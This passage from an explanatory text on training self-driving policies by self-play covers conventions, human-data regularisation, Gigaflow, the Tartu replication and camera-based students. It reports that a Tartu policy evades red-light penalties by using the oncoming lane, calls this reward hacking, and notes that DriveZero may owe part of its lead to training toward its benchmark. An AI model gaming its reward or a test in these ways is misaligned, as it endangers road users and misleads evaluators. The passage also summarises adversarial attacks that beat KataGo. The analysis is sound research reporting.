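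Inspecting an agent's network might help locate problems with its reward. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compares driving agents trained with three rewards on 50 recorded traffic scenarios. The share of attention on the navigation route differed by a factor of two between two of the rewards, and the paper proposes using such measurements to check whether a reward teaches the agent to monitor the right things. The check can show that an agent ignores pedestrians, but it is weaker evidence that an agent correctly uses what it monitors, since the Pong agents that relied on their opponent's paddle also appeared to be watching the ball.

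## Sharing the road with people

A self-driving car trained with a well-designed reward and accurately simulated brakes can still crash because an oncoming driver expected it to wait. In self-play, the other driver is a copy of the car's own policy, so this kind of misunderstanding disappears during training.

In games such as chess, there is a good theoretical reason to train this way. When two players' interests are directly opposed, suitable self-play methods converge to a minimax strategy, the one with the best return against its worst possible opponent:

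$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu}\ J(\pi, \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the opponent's policy and $J$ is the first player's expected return. In a balanced game, a player with this strategy does not lose on average against anyone (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*).

In a cooperative task, an agent trained with copies of itself can score much lower when its partner plays differently from those copies. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games in which an agent expects a person to play perfectly. When the person makes a mistake, the agent gets 7 points instead of the expected 3 in the competitive game, but only 1 instead of the expected 8 in the cooperative game.

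### Two cars at a narrow bridge

Suppose two cars meet at a sloping bridge wide enough for only one. The table gives the uphill car's payoff first and the downhill car's second.

| | Downhill car waits | Downhill car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Uphill car waits | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Uphill car goes | 2, 1 | −10, −10 |

If one car goes and the other waits, neither can gain by changing only its own choice, so either order is an equilibrium. The two orders are equally good overall. "Uphill first" and "downhill first" both work as conventions, and self-play can settle on either.

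Suppose the policy learns "uphill first". Among its copies, it averages 1.5 points over the two positions. If local drivers follow "downhill first", the policy crashes whenever it is the uphill car, and both cars wait whenever it is the downhill car. Its average falls to −5. Training on more bridges would not reveal the problem, because the copies all follow the same rule as one another on every bridge.

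Always waiting would prevent the crash and earn 0.5 on average with these drivers, but if both cars always waited, neither would ever cross. Real drivers can also brake, edge forward or flash their headlights. Those signals are conventions too, and a flash can mean "after you" in one country and "I'm coming through" in another.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to train agents that avoid arbitrary conventions. In their simplest example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two agents trained separately match only about one time in nine.

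Their method, Other-Play, shuffles the labels of equivalent choices for one partner during training. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. The agents learn to choose the 0.9 lever, the only one that both can identify. Some choices offer no such way out, though. Hu and colleagues also mention the choice between driving on the left and driving on the right, and a car can't solve that one by driving down the middle. People have already chosen a side, so the car has to learn which.

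### Hanabi, Overcooked and Diplomacy

Researchers first measured this problem in games. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other a limited number of hints. Carroll and colleagues describe agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a code that no person would immediately understand.

Other-Play did not fully solve the problem. In three-player Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents averaged 23.98 with their own copies and 17.36 with agents from other runs of the same training method. In mixed teams with a bot cloned from human play, they averaged 12.18. Results with actual people were less discouraging. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives 15.8 as the best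 documented average for an agent playing with people, compared with 17 for pairs of people online. The people came from different groups, so the comparison is rough. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) found that older methods still scored well in self-play and poorly in cross-play, while its own agents scored slightly lower in self-play but more consistently.

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They trained two models to imitate human players, using separate sets of recorded games, and used one as a training partner and the other as a test partner. Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves and much worse with the test partner. The test partner's mistakes explained only part of the drop, since an agent trained directly with that partner did far better. An agent trained with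 the training partner also did better with the test partner than the self-play agents did, even though its training partner was crude and sometimes got stuck.

The same pattern was weaker with real people. Training with the human model helped in most kitchens, and significantly in some. This result suggests caution about any experiment that substitutes a model for people. Recently, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both partners and kitchens in training and tested its agents with 73 people. It reports better coordination with unfamiliar people than with earlier methods.

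Diplomacy allows a closer comparison, because the same method can play both its two-player and seven-player versions. Players move armies around a map of Europe, and one player's unit can support another's attack. A support order works only if it exactly matches the attack, so allies have to plan for the same attack, and in the version used here they can't talk to each other.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play without human data. In the two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players, averaging 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player version, where an equal share is 14.3%, one DORA scored 11% against six copies of an agent built on human data, and one copy of that agent scored 1.1% against six DORAs. Each agent did badly when outnumbered by the other, which suggests that they followed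 incompatible conventions. A DORA from one training run also scored only 3% to 8% among DORAs from another. Self-driving cars from different companies could therefore have trouble with each other as well as with people.

In the 2022 tournament, Bakhtin and colleagues put one agent at a time into games with six people. DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd of 43 regular participants. An agent called Diplodocus-High scored 27% and ranked first. Its training penalised it for departing from a policy cloned from human play. It assumed that other players followed human habits to varying degrees, and it departed from those habits more freely itself. The error of about four percentage points is too large to show whether it was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is clear.

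### Blind spots in Go

The minimax guarantee applies to a strategy that self-play has solved for, and a neural network trained on Go only approximates one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to defeat KataGo, a leading Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without retraining, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

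KataGo's developers responded by starting some self-play games from positions typical of the attack, which involves a ring of stones. The share of these games grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new opponents that still beat the strengthened program. One won 91% of its games against the strongest network from the end of 2023 with a different attack, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones. This attack was less effective when KataGo searched more positions before each move.

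DORA had similar weaknesses. After it beat top players at two-player Diplomacy, an opponent trained to exploit it won about 90% of their games. Few drivers will search for a car's weaknesses so systematically, but a large fleet can meet an unusual situation by chance. Good results against strong opponents, or over many ordinary trips, give limited information about such cases.

### Half an hour of human driving

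Self-play alone can produce competent simulated traffic. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on Waymo scenes and tested it on 10,000 others. About 99.8% of the simulated road users reached their destinations, with collisions and off-road incidents together below 0.8%. But the policy controlled every road user, so the test did not measure how it would perform among human road users.

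Developers can write human conventions into a driving policy's reward by hand, as Gigaflow's developers did with nine tuned terms. In the 2026 experiment described earlier, Cornelisse and colleagues instead kept the simple reward for arriving safely and added recordings of human driving to self-play to supply the conventions.

They first trained a policy $\tau$ to copy recorded human driving, a method called behaviour cloning. For the half-hour version, they used 200 nine-second clips of expert drivers at the wheel of Waymo's cars. They then froze the clone and trained a new policy $\pi_\theta$ from scratch by self-play for 20 billion steps, minimising

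$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot|o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|o)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the usual PPO objective, written as a loss, and $\lambda = 0.075$ sets the strength of the second. The second term measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the clone's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

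$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \tau(a|o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a|o)}{\pi(a|o)}$$

Suppose the clone waits at the bridge with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. A policy with the same probabilities has a divergence of zero, while one with the probabilities reversed has a divergence of 1.76. Both conventions earn the same reward in self-play, so even a small penalty on divergence can lead the agent to learn the human one.

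The penalty is calculated in situations that the new policy reaches. Throughout training, the self-play policy practises recovering from its own mistakes, which a clone trained only on recordings does not get to do. The full run takes about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The table gives results on 10,000 unseen scenes in which all other road users follow their recorded paths. SMART is an imitation model trained on Waymo's full training set and then fine-tuned in simulation. The score is again the share of trips completed without colliding or leaving the road.

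| Policy | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Off-road | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.967 |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.941 |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.968 |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.973 |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.976 |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.654 |

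Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made no clear further difference. The remaining collisions were also milder. The share in which the car's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

The overall score barely changed, however, because the car left the road more than twice as often. Half an hour of data mostly replaced one kind of failure with another. That is probably an improvement, but it did not make the car three times safer.

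It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from conventions. The regularised policy kept longer gaps and yielded more at junctions, but it also drove more slowly, which might have prevented many of the collisions by itself. It took 6.4 seconds on average to reach its destination, compared with 3.8 seconds for the policy trained by self-play alone. The self-play policy learned to rush because discounting made early arrival more rewarding. Training another policy with a simple speed penalty would help to separate the two effects.

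The method also needs more recordings than the half hour of demonstrations, because the policy practised on 50,000 Waymo scenes. These scenes are cheaper to collect than good demonstrations.

### A larger model of human driving

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the small clone with a large pretrained model of traffic. This reference model receives the whole scene, while the policy receives only its surroundings within 50 metres. The policy trained for one billion steps, with an added reward for actions that are likely under the reference model. Training also used a divergence penalty, but in the opposite direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

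The direction of the divergence matters when people act differently in the same situation. Suppose half of drivers wait behind a cyclist and half overtake. A policy that always waits has a divergence of only 0.69 under SPACeR's penalty, so it can keep to one human option with a fairly small penalty. Under the penalty that Cornelisse and colleagues use, the divergence is infinite because the policy never overtakes, as some people do. Their penalty therefore pushes the policy to keep the whole range of human behaviour.

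SPACeR scored 0.741 on a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.716 for self-play tied to a small clone. The best imitation model scored 0.766, but its network was about 50 times larger and ran at about a tenth of the speed. The divergence penalty accounted for most of SPACeR's gain, and the reward for likely actions added little.

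A weaker reference model was nearly as useful. The SPACeR policy still reached 0.732 when its reference model scored only 0.636. This agrees with Cornelisse and colleagues' finding that a rough model of human driving is enough when the policy learns its skill through self-play. Neither experiment shows that a large model is needed to avoid collisions.

The realism measure can penalise safe driving. Chang and colleagues describe a car that continued safely along the road but lost points because the recorded driver had turned into a car park. The measure can also reward a policy for repeating apparent collisions that were really sensor errors.

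### Recorded drivers cannot react

The main weakness of the collision results is that the test used recordings of people. A recorded driver doesn't brake when the policy cuts in, so the results include some crashes that a real driver would have prevented. The test can also miss problems, because a recorded driver never hesitates, takes offence or misreads what the car is about to do. At the narrow bridge, who goes first is already fixed in the recording, so the policy only has to avoid the other driver.

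Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies among recorded road users, without self-play. When tested among recordings, these policies had at-fault collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of runs, a lower rate than any policy in the table. The rate rose to 0.8% to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. A policy can therefore do very well on the test with recordings by adapting to traffic that never responds.

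A second test used simulated cars that do react, on the 200 difficult scenes described earlier. These cars follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed to keep a safe gap. The at-fault rate was 3.8% without human data, 2.8% with 30 minutes and 3.6% with 3 hours. With recorded traffic, the rates were 4.9%, 2.6% and 2.8%, so the benefit of human data was smaller and less consistent when the other cars could respond. But a rule for keeping a gap is a poor model of how people negotiate a junction, and these small differences may be noise.

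Only a test with people can show whether the driving result holds outside the model. A driving simulator with human participants would be a safe way to start, and researchers have already run equivalent tests in Hanabi, Overcooked and Diplomacy. In Overcooked, the advantage shrank when real people replaced the model, so it could shrink in driving too.

### Copied faults and other countries

A policy can learn from people without copying all their faults. Among recorded traffic, the half-hour clone scored 0.371 on its own, while the self-play policy trained with it scored 0.968. The reward penalised collisions, so self-play could correct the clone's dangerous mistakes.

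The reward offers no such protection against faults it has no term for. Speeding is one such fault, so if the recorded drivers habitually exceed the limit, both the penalty and the discounted reward favour speeding. The penalty also treats bad habits and useful conventions alike, since both are things that people do.

The regularised policies may leave the road more often because they copy human drivers. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' own movements in the simulator, it measured an off-road rate of 0.8%, or 1.2% after the movements were rounded to the actions available to the policy. The regularised policies had similar rates of 1.1% to 1.4%. Some of the incidents in the human data are probably errors in the map or the recording, but the policy would still learn to reproduce them.

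Diplodocus suggests a partial remedy, which is to predict that other people will follow human habits but hold the agent less tightly to them. A car could then predict speeding by others without speeding itself. The driving experiment used the same penalty for every road user, so it did not test this.

The study also did not test driving in another country. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that half an hour of clips may have been enough because Waymo's data are so uniform. Because the clips come from American roads, the penalty would pull a car in Britain towards the wrong side of the road. Developers would need local recordings to train a new clone and local scenes for self-play.

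Half an hour of those recordings would probably be enough to learn which side to drive on and how much space to leave, but rarer customs would need more. If drivers meet at a narrow bridge once every ten hours of driving, a random half-hour sample has about a 5% chance of including such a meeting. Without one, the clone would have no example of who goes first, and self-play could again settle on the wrong rule.

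## Driving policies trained by self-play and tested elsewhere

A policy can learn a great deal about driving by practising with copies of itself, though it cannot learn local customs this way. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for 1.6 billion kilometres in Gigaflow, a simulator they built at Apple, without any human driving data. The policy beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, although it had trained on none of them. Other groups have since tried to reproduce the result, to drive from camera images, and to move such policies to new cities.

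### What Gigaflow simulates

Gigaflow represents each road user as a box with a size, position, heading and speed, and the road as a set of points along its lanes and edges. Using this representation instead of producing images makes the simulator fast. One computer with eight graphics processors runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles, and completes a full trillion-step training run in under ten days. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at less than $5 per million kilometres, so the whole run costs less than $8,000.

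The agents drive on eight synthetic maps with 136 kilometres of road in total. The program stretches, skews and mirrors the maps at random. Mirroring turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, which presumably helped the policy in test scenes from places where people drive on the left.

One network with six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. To stop them all from behaving alike, the program gives each agent its own reward weights:

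$$R_i = \sum_j c_{ij}\, R_{ij}$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s reward for item $j$, such as reaching its goal, avoiding collisions or stopping at red lights, and $c_{ij}$ is a randomly drawn weight. Each agent observes only its own weights. An agent with a low weight on red lights may run them, so the others have to learn to watch for crossing traffic even on a green light. For a test, the developers can set the weights to cautious values without retraining. However, the random weights vary only the importance of the listed items, and none of these items represents a local habit about who goes first at a narrow bridge.

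Most simulated driving is uneventful, so most actions turn out about as well as expected (their advantage is close to zero). Gigaflow therefore discards up to 80% of its samples and trains on those where the action turned out clearly better or worse. Some skills still took a lot of practice. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps the cars left their lanes and crashed, after 10 billion they merged unreliably, and after 100 billion all of them got through.

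### What the benchmarks measure

The CARLA benchmark uses routes of one to three kilometres with hand-designed hazards, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. The other two, nuPlan and Waymax, use scenarios that start from recorded traffic and last 8 to 14 seconds, during which the car covers less than 100 metres. Gigaflow scored 93.8 out of 100 on the standard nuPlan test. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 92.1 on the same test for a planner with hand-written rules.

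Gigaflow's policy collided in 15 of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, and its developers blamed none of these collisions on the policy. They attributed nine to sensor noise or to scenes that began with vehicles already overlapping, four to pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles running red lights. In Waymax, they counted 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes and considered only five both avoidable and the policy's fault. The developers made these judgements themselves, though they published videos of the incidents. If they are right, the policy has nearly reached the highest score the benchmarks allow, so a better policy would be hard to recognise.

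A policy that outscores the human driver in this nuPlan test has also not shown that it drives better. The simulated cars in the test adjust their speed to the traffic ahead. Wu and colleagues list a score of only 82.05 for the original human drive replayed among these cars. The person drove among real cars that moved differently, and the replay cannot adapt to the simulated ones.

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as good driving. CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, whereas nuPlan doesn't penalize running red lights and strongly rewards progress.

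The figure of over 3 million kilometres between incidents comes from a separate test, in which Gigaflow's policy controlled all the traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the random disturbances used in training, let the policy act more often, and gave every agent weights that put safety first. Agents then drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents. This is strong evidence that the policy rarely makes mistakes among cautious copies of itself, but weak evidence about human traffic, because the copies share their conventions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that nobody can make claims about the physical world until the policy has been transferred to it.

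### A smaller version for the streets of Tartu

At the University of Tartu, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, aiming eventually to drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They used PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, and a detailed map with 436 kilometres of the city's lanes. Each episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and takes place in a square 200 metres across, with 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, plus parked vehicles and pedestrians who follow fixed paths.

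They trained two networks, each for eight to ten days on one graphics processor. One is a Transformer that receives only the current situation, and the other is a simpler design, called Deep Sets, that also has memory. Both are about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's network. The table compares all three networks on CARLA's standard test routes, and its last three rows give the rate of each kind of infraction.

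| | Tartu Transformer | Tartu Deep Sets | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving in training | 57 years | 630 years | 9,500 years |
| Driving score | 29 | 30 | 93 |
| Share of route completed | 84% | 56% | 97% |
| Infraction multiplier | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Red-light violations | 2.20 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Stop-sign violations | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

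CARLA scores each route by multiplying the share completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. The Transformer would score about 80 with Gigaflow's infraction factor, but only about 40 with Gigaflow's route completion while keeping its own infraction factor, so most of the gap comes from infractions. The Transformer had fewer collisions with vehicles than Gigaflow on these routes and about as many across three sets of routes, so those collisions do not explain the gap.

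Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. The simulator they trained the policy in penalises a car that touches the line while the light is red, but CARLA also penalises one that has passed the line and not yet fully entered the junction.

In the other 16%, the policy drove round the signal. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, so a car can avoid the penalty by passing in the oncoming lane. This is reward hacking, and it would be dangerous on any road. If the same shares hold on the standard routes, the Transformer's rate of red-light violations would still be about 35 times Gigaflow's after correcting the difference in rules.

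The car ran stop signs for a simpler reason. The map doesn't distinguish them from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu, so the researchers gave no penalty for driving past a stop sign. In 62% of 117 violations, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, it did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, about 16 cases, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

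### Good coordination, wrong rules

To study traffic rules directly, the Tartu researchers built scenes in which a car on a side road and a car on the main road would collide if neither changed speed. A line on the side road marked where its driver should give way. In 63 scenes there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene.

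The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. As at the narrow bridge, this works when every car runs the same policy, but it is risky when a human driver on Tartu's main road expects the car from the side road to wait.

The results at pedestrian crossings also depend on what counts as yielding. When a pedestrian stood waiting, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, Sisask and colleagues report that it yielded in 85% of scenes, but that includes 71% in which it drove past behind the pedestrian and only 14% in which it stopped. In the remaining 15%, it crossed in front. Passing behind someone may be safe if they keep walking, as these simulated pedestrians always did, but a real person may hesitate or turn back.

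Other skills did transfer to the constructed scenes. In 127 of 128 scenes where the car started in the wrong lane for its turn, the policy changed lanes first, although it often did so only one to three seconds before a left turn.

The policies also needed to train with varied vehicles. The simulator multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1, and varied its grip. Policies trained without the steering and acceleration factors steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. The Transformer has no memory with which to infer these factors, so it presumably learned to keep correcting its course, which works for a range of cars.

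### How much of the gap is scale?

Gigaflow's policy trained on about 170 times as much simulated driving as the Tartu Transformer. The merging test suggests that some skills need that much practice, and the Tartu policies might negotiate traffic better after a longer run. But the Deep Sets network trained on eleven times as much driving as the Transformer and scored about the same. The two networks differ in design, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that more driving alone would close the gap. In preliminary experiments, larger networks made little difference either.

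Jaeger and colleagues found further evidence that scale isn't the whole explanation. With the simple reward described earlier, their best policy scored 93.1 on nuPlan after training on a thousandth as much data as Gigaflow. The test used short scenes in which red lights don't count toward the score, so the result doesn't show that a small training run is enough for everything Gigaflow can do.

More training cannot fix faults caused by the reward. The reward gave the Tartu policy no incentive to stop at a stop sign, and a better-trained policy would probably use the gap beside a red light more reliably. Correcting these faults requires a new penalty or examples of human behaviour. Some rules are hard to write as penalties. Sisask and colleagues, for example, have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a line. They suggest adding human data to self-play, as Cornelisse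 and colleagues did.

Besides the conflicting red-light rules, other differences between training and test caused failures. CARLA surrounds its lamp posts with boxes that reach into the road, so the researchers left lamp posts out of the policy's observations, and the policy sometimes hit them. It also stopped partway through tight turns that it had room to complete, perhaps because Tartu has few such turns. Gigaflow had an advantage here because its eight maps came from CARLA, so it had trained on similar roads, though never on the benchmark's routes.

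These causes have not yet been fully separated. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights much as they did, yet its policy almost never ran a red light. Retraining the Tartu policy with CARLA's red-light rule, and changing nothing else, would show how much of the gap that rule accounts for.

### From boxes to camera images

A real car has no list of exact positions to work from. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) address this in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* with Gigapixel, a version of PufferDrive that draws the view from each car. The drawings are crude, with road users as plain boxes, lane lines as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. With these drawings, the simulator runs about 50,000 agent steps per second on one graphics processor.

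Training a large network to drive from these images by trial and error would take too long, so the researchers first train a small teacher network that receives exact positions. The teacher learns by self-play with randomised reward weights, as in Gigaflow, for 25 billion steps.

A larger student network then learns from the images. The student drives every car in the simulator, and at each situation it reaches, the program works out what path the teacher would have taken from there. Training minimises

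$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\ \tau_i\big)\right]$$

where $S$ is a situation the student reached, $o_i$ is the view from car $i$, $\tau_i$ is the teacher's path, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}$ measures the difference between that path and the student's. Because the student drives, it also learns to recover from its own mistakes, as in ordinary self-play. In a test with a smaller network, this method reached a given score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images.

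The student still knows only boxes and strips. For the last stage, Rowe and colleagues pair real camera images with drawings of the same moments. They freeze the part of the student that plans and retrain the part that interprets images, minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}} + \lambda\left\lVert E_{\text{real}} - E_{\text{sim}} \right\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the path planned from the photograph with the one planned from the drawing. In the second term, $E_{\text{real}}$ and $E_{\text{sim}}$ are the network's internal descriptions of the two images, and $\lambda$ sets that term's weight. In a simpler version of the student, leaving out the second term cut the HUGSIM score from 33.2 to 18.5.

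The HUGSIM benchmark reconstructs real streets from recordings, so the camera view changes realistically as the policy drives. The table compares Gigapixel's student with a network of the same kind trained to imitate human driving.

| HUGSIM difficulty | Trained by imitation | Trained with Gigapixel |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| Medium | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Extreme | 32.5 | 21.6 |
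| Overall | 35.7 | 38.5 |

Nearly all of the overall gain comes from the medium scenes. With equal weight on the four levels, the averages would be 39.8 and 40.0, so the lead depends on the benchmark's mix of scenes.

In the extreme scenes, other cars try to cause a collision. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitation-trained policy often escaped by driving fast, while their own policy gave way and got stuck. Across the whole benchmark, their policy collided at an average of 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the imitation-trained one. The score doesn't fully reflect the advantage of slower collisions, but a car that gets stuck whenever others behave aggressively would be a problem in a city.

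A teacher that knows exact positions can also act on information the student doesn't have. It may brake for a cyclist behind a van when the student's image shows only the van. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pictura*, avoid this problem by removing the teacher. Their faster renderer made it practical to train a policy by self-play directly from rendered camera views, for 50 billion steps. The policy learned to slow down where its view ends and speed up again once it can see that the road is clear. It drove nearly as well as a version that received exact positions, but it used only rendered images, and Yin and colleagues leave the transfer to real camera images for later work.

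### Imitation as the rival route

The imitation-trained network in the table can also improve without reinforcement learning. Rowe and colleagues added simulated scenes of recovery from unusual positions, from a collection called SimScale, to its training data. Its HUGSIM score rose to 38.1, just below Gigapixel's 38.5. On NAVSIM-v2, another benchmark with real camera images, its score rose from 48.3 to 54.7, above Gigapixel's 50.1.

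*DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a system that did better still. It also uses a teacher trained by reinforcement learning on exact positions and a student that drives from camera images. The student learns the teacher's paths for recorded moments and never drives during training. The system scored 51.5 on NAVSIM-v2 without the SimScale scenes and 57.1 with them. The version with those scenes scored 46.6 on HUGSIM.

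On NAVSIM-v2, adding the scenes raised the scores of both approaches by about six points, while DriveZero and the imitation-trained network differed by two to three points. Even that difference may not come from reinforcement learning, because DriveZero uses a different image-processing network.

DriveZero's claim to surpass a human driver should be treated with caution. On the earlier version of NAVSIM, which scores a plan for the next few seconds, the system scored 95.3 and the recorded human 94.8. The human scored 100 for both avoiding collisions and staying on the road, while DriveZero scored 99.2 and 99.4. DriveZero scored higher overall because it made more progress along the route. It also trains part of its network to predict this benchmark's score and uses the prediction to choose between possible paths, so some of its lead may come from training for the benchmark.

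In the report, self-play brought little benefit on the nuPlan benchmark, where the other cars follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. Xiaomi still uses self-play for the version it intends for real roads, because cars that follow this rule don't respond to another car as people do. A benchmark with such traffic can therefore miss benefits of self-play.

### Harder scenes and new cities

Wu and colleagues, at the simulation company Applied Intuition, criticise Gigaflow for using a small set of synthetic maps and leaving out situations that any real driver meets. Their simulator, TerraZero, uses real road layouts and adds roadworks, crashed cars, badly timed traffic lights and jaywalking pedestrians. Some of the other vehicles follow hand-written rules, so the policy also meets drivers that are not copies of itself. TerraZero's policy scored 94.2 on nuPlan, against Gigaflow's 93.8.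 Such a small difference is hard to interpret, since Wu and colleagues list 90.6 for the system of Jaeger and colleagues, who report 93.1 for their best version. TerraZero's lead on InterPlan, a benchmark with roadworks and accident sites, is more informative about whether the added scenes help.

A map can also help a policy adapt to another country. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that had learned from human driving in Boston. It reached its destination in only 42% of test scenes from Singapore, where people drive on the left. NOMAD, the paper's method, continued training the policy by self-play on Singapore's map, with local speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of local drivers. A penalty kept its driving close to what it had learned in Boston except where the new map made a change useful.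 Its success rate rose to over 90%, and it drove more like people in Singapore.

This answers part of the earlier question about driving abroad, because a map shows which side to drive on. The policy would still have to learn from people any custom that isn't on the map, such as what a flash of the headlights means. A success rate of around 90% on nine-second scenes is also far too low for driving on a street.

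### What has driven on public roads

Most of this evidence does not come from driving on real roads. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, Wang and colleagues tested their policies in a simulator, and Gigapixel's real images came from recordings. Sisask and colleagues still intend to drive in Tartu, but consider their collision rates too high and their policy's handling of traffic rules too inconsistent. *DriveZero* mentions real-world deployment with self-play, but its benchmark scores cannot be converted into a crash rate. The simulator-trained van described earlier did drive on real streets, but only slowly and in isolated scenarios.

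Driverless taxis have far more experience. Wang and colleagues say that autonomous vehicles now outperform people in certain environments but operate reliably on only a small part of the world's roads. They say that companies usually expand to a new city by collecting data on human driving there and training further on it. Imitation therefore plays a large part, but it is unclear from this description how much reinforcement learning the companies add.

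Published research only hints at how Waymo trained the software in its taxis. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest combining self-play with recorded driving. As an example, they cite *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), in which researchers at Waymo and Google add reinforcement learning to imitation. The paper is evidence that Waymo has studied the combination, but it does not establish that the taxis' software was trained this way.

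Crash statistics cannot settle this either, because they measure the safety of a whole service. A robotaxi's crash rate depends on its sensors, maps, hand-written safety rules and remote assistance, and on where and when the company lets it drive. A low rate can show that the service is safer than human drivers on the same roads, even if nobody outside the company knows how it trained the policy.

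That comparison with human drivers is fair only if it counts the same kinds of crash on similar streets. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for the United States, and up to one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. A fleet that crashed once every 200,000 kilometres would have about four times the human crash rate by the first figure and about an eighth of it by the second.

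To measure what reinforcement learning contributes, an operator could run two versions of its software on the same streets, one trained with it and one without. Suppose the version trained without it crashes once every 500,000 kilometres and the version trained with it crashes once every million. Each version would have to drive about 25 million kilometres to give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large fleet could cover that distance, but outsiders could check the result only if the operator published crashes and mileage separately for each version.

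## Training on many generated worlds

Wu and colleagues had to think of roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalkers before adding them to their driving simulator. A program that generates worlds can produce more variety than a team can build by hand. The oldest such programs follow hand-written rules. Researchers have since added teacher algorithms that select worlds worth training on, and models that learn to generate scenes from video or text.

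### XLand, where the goal changes too

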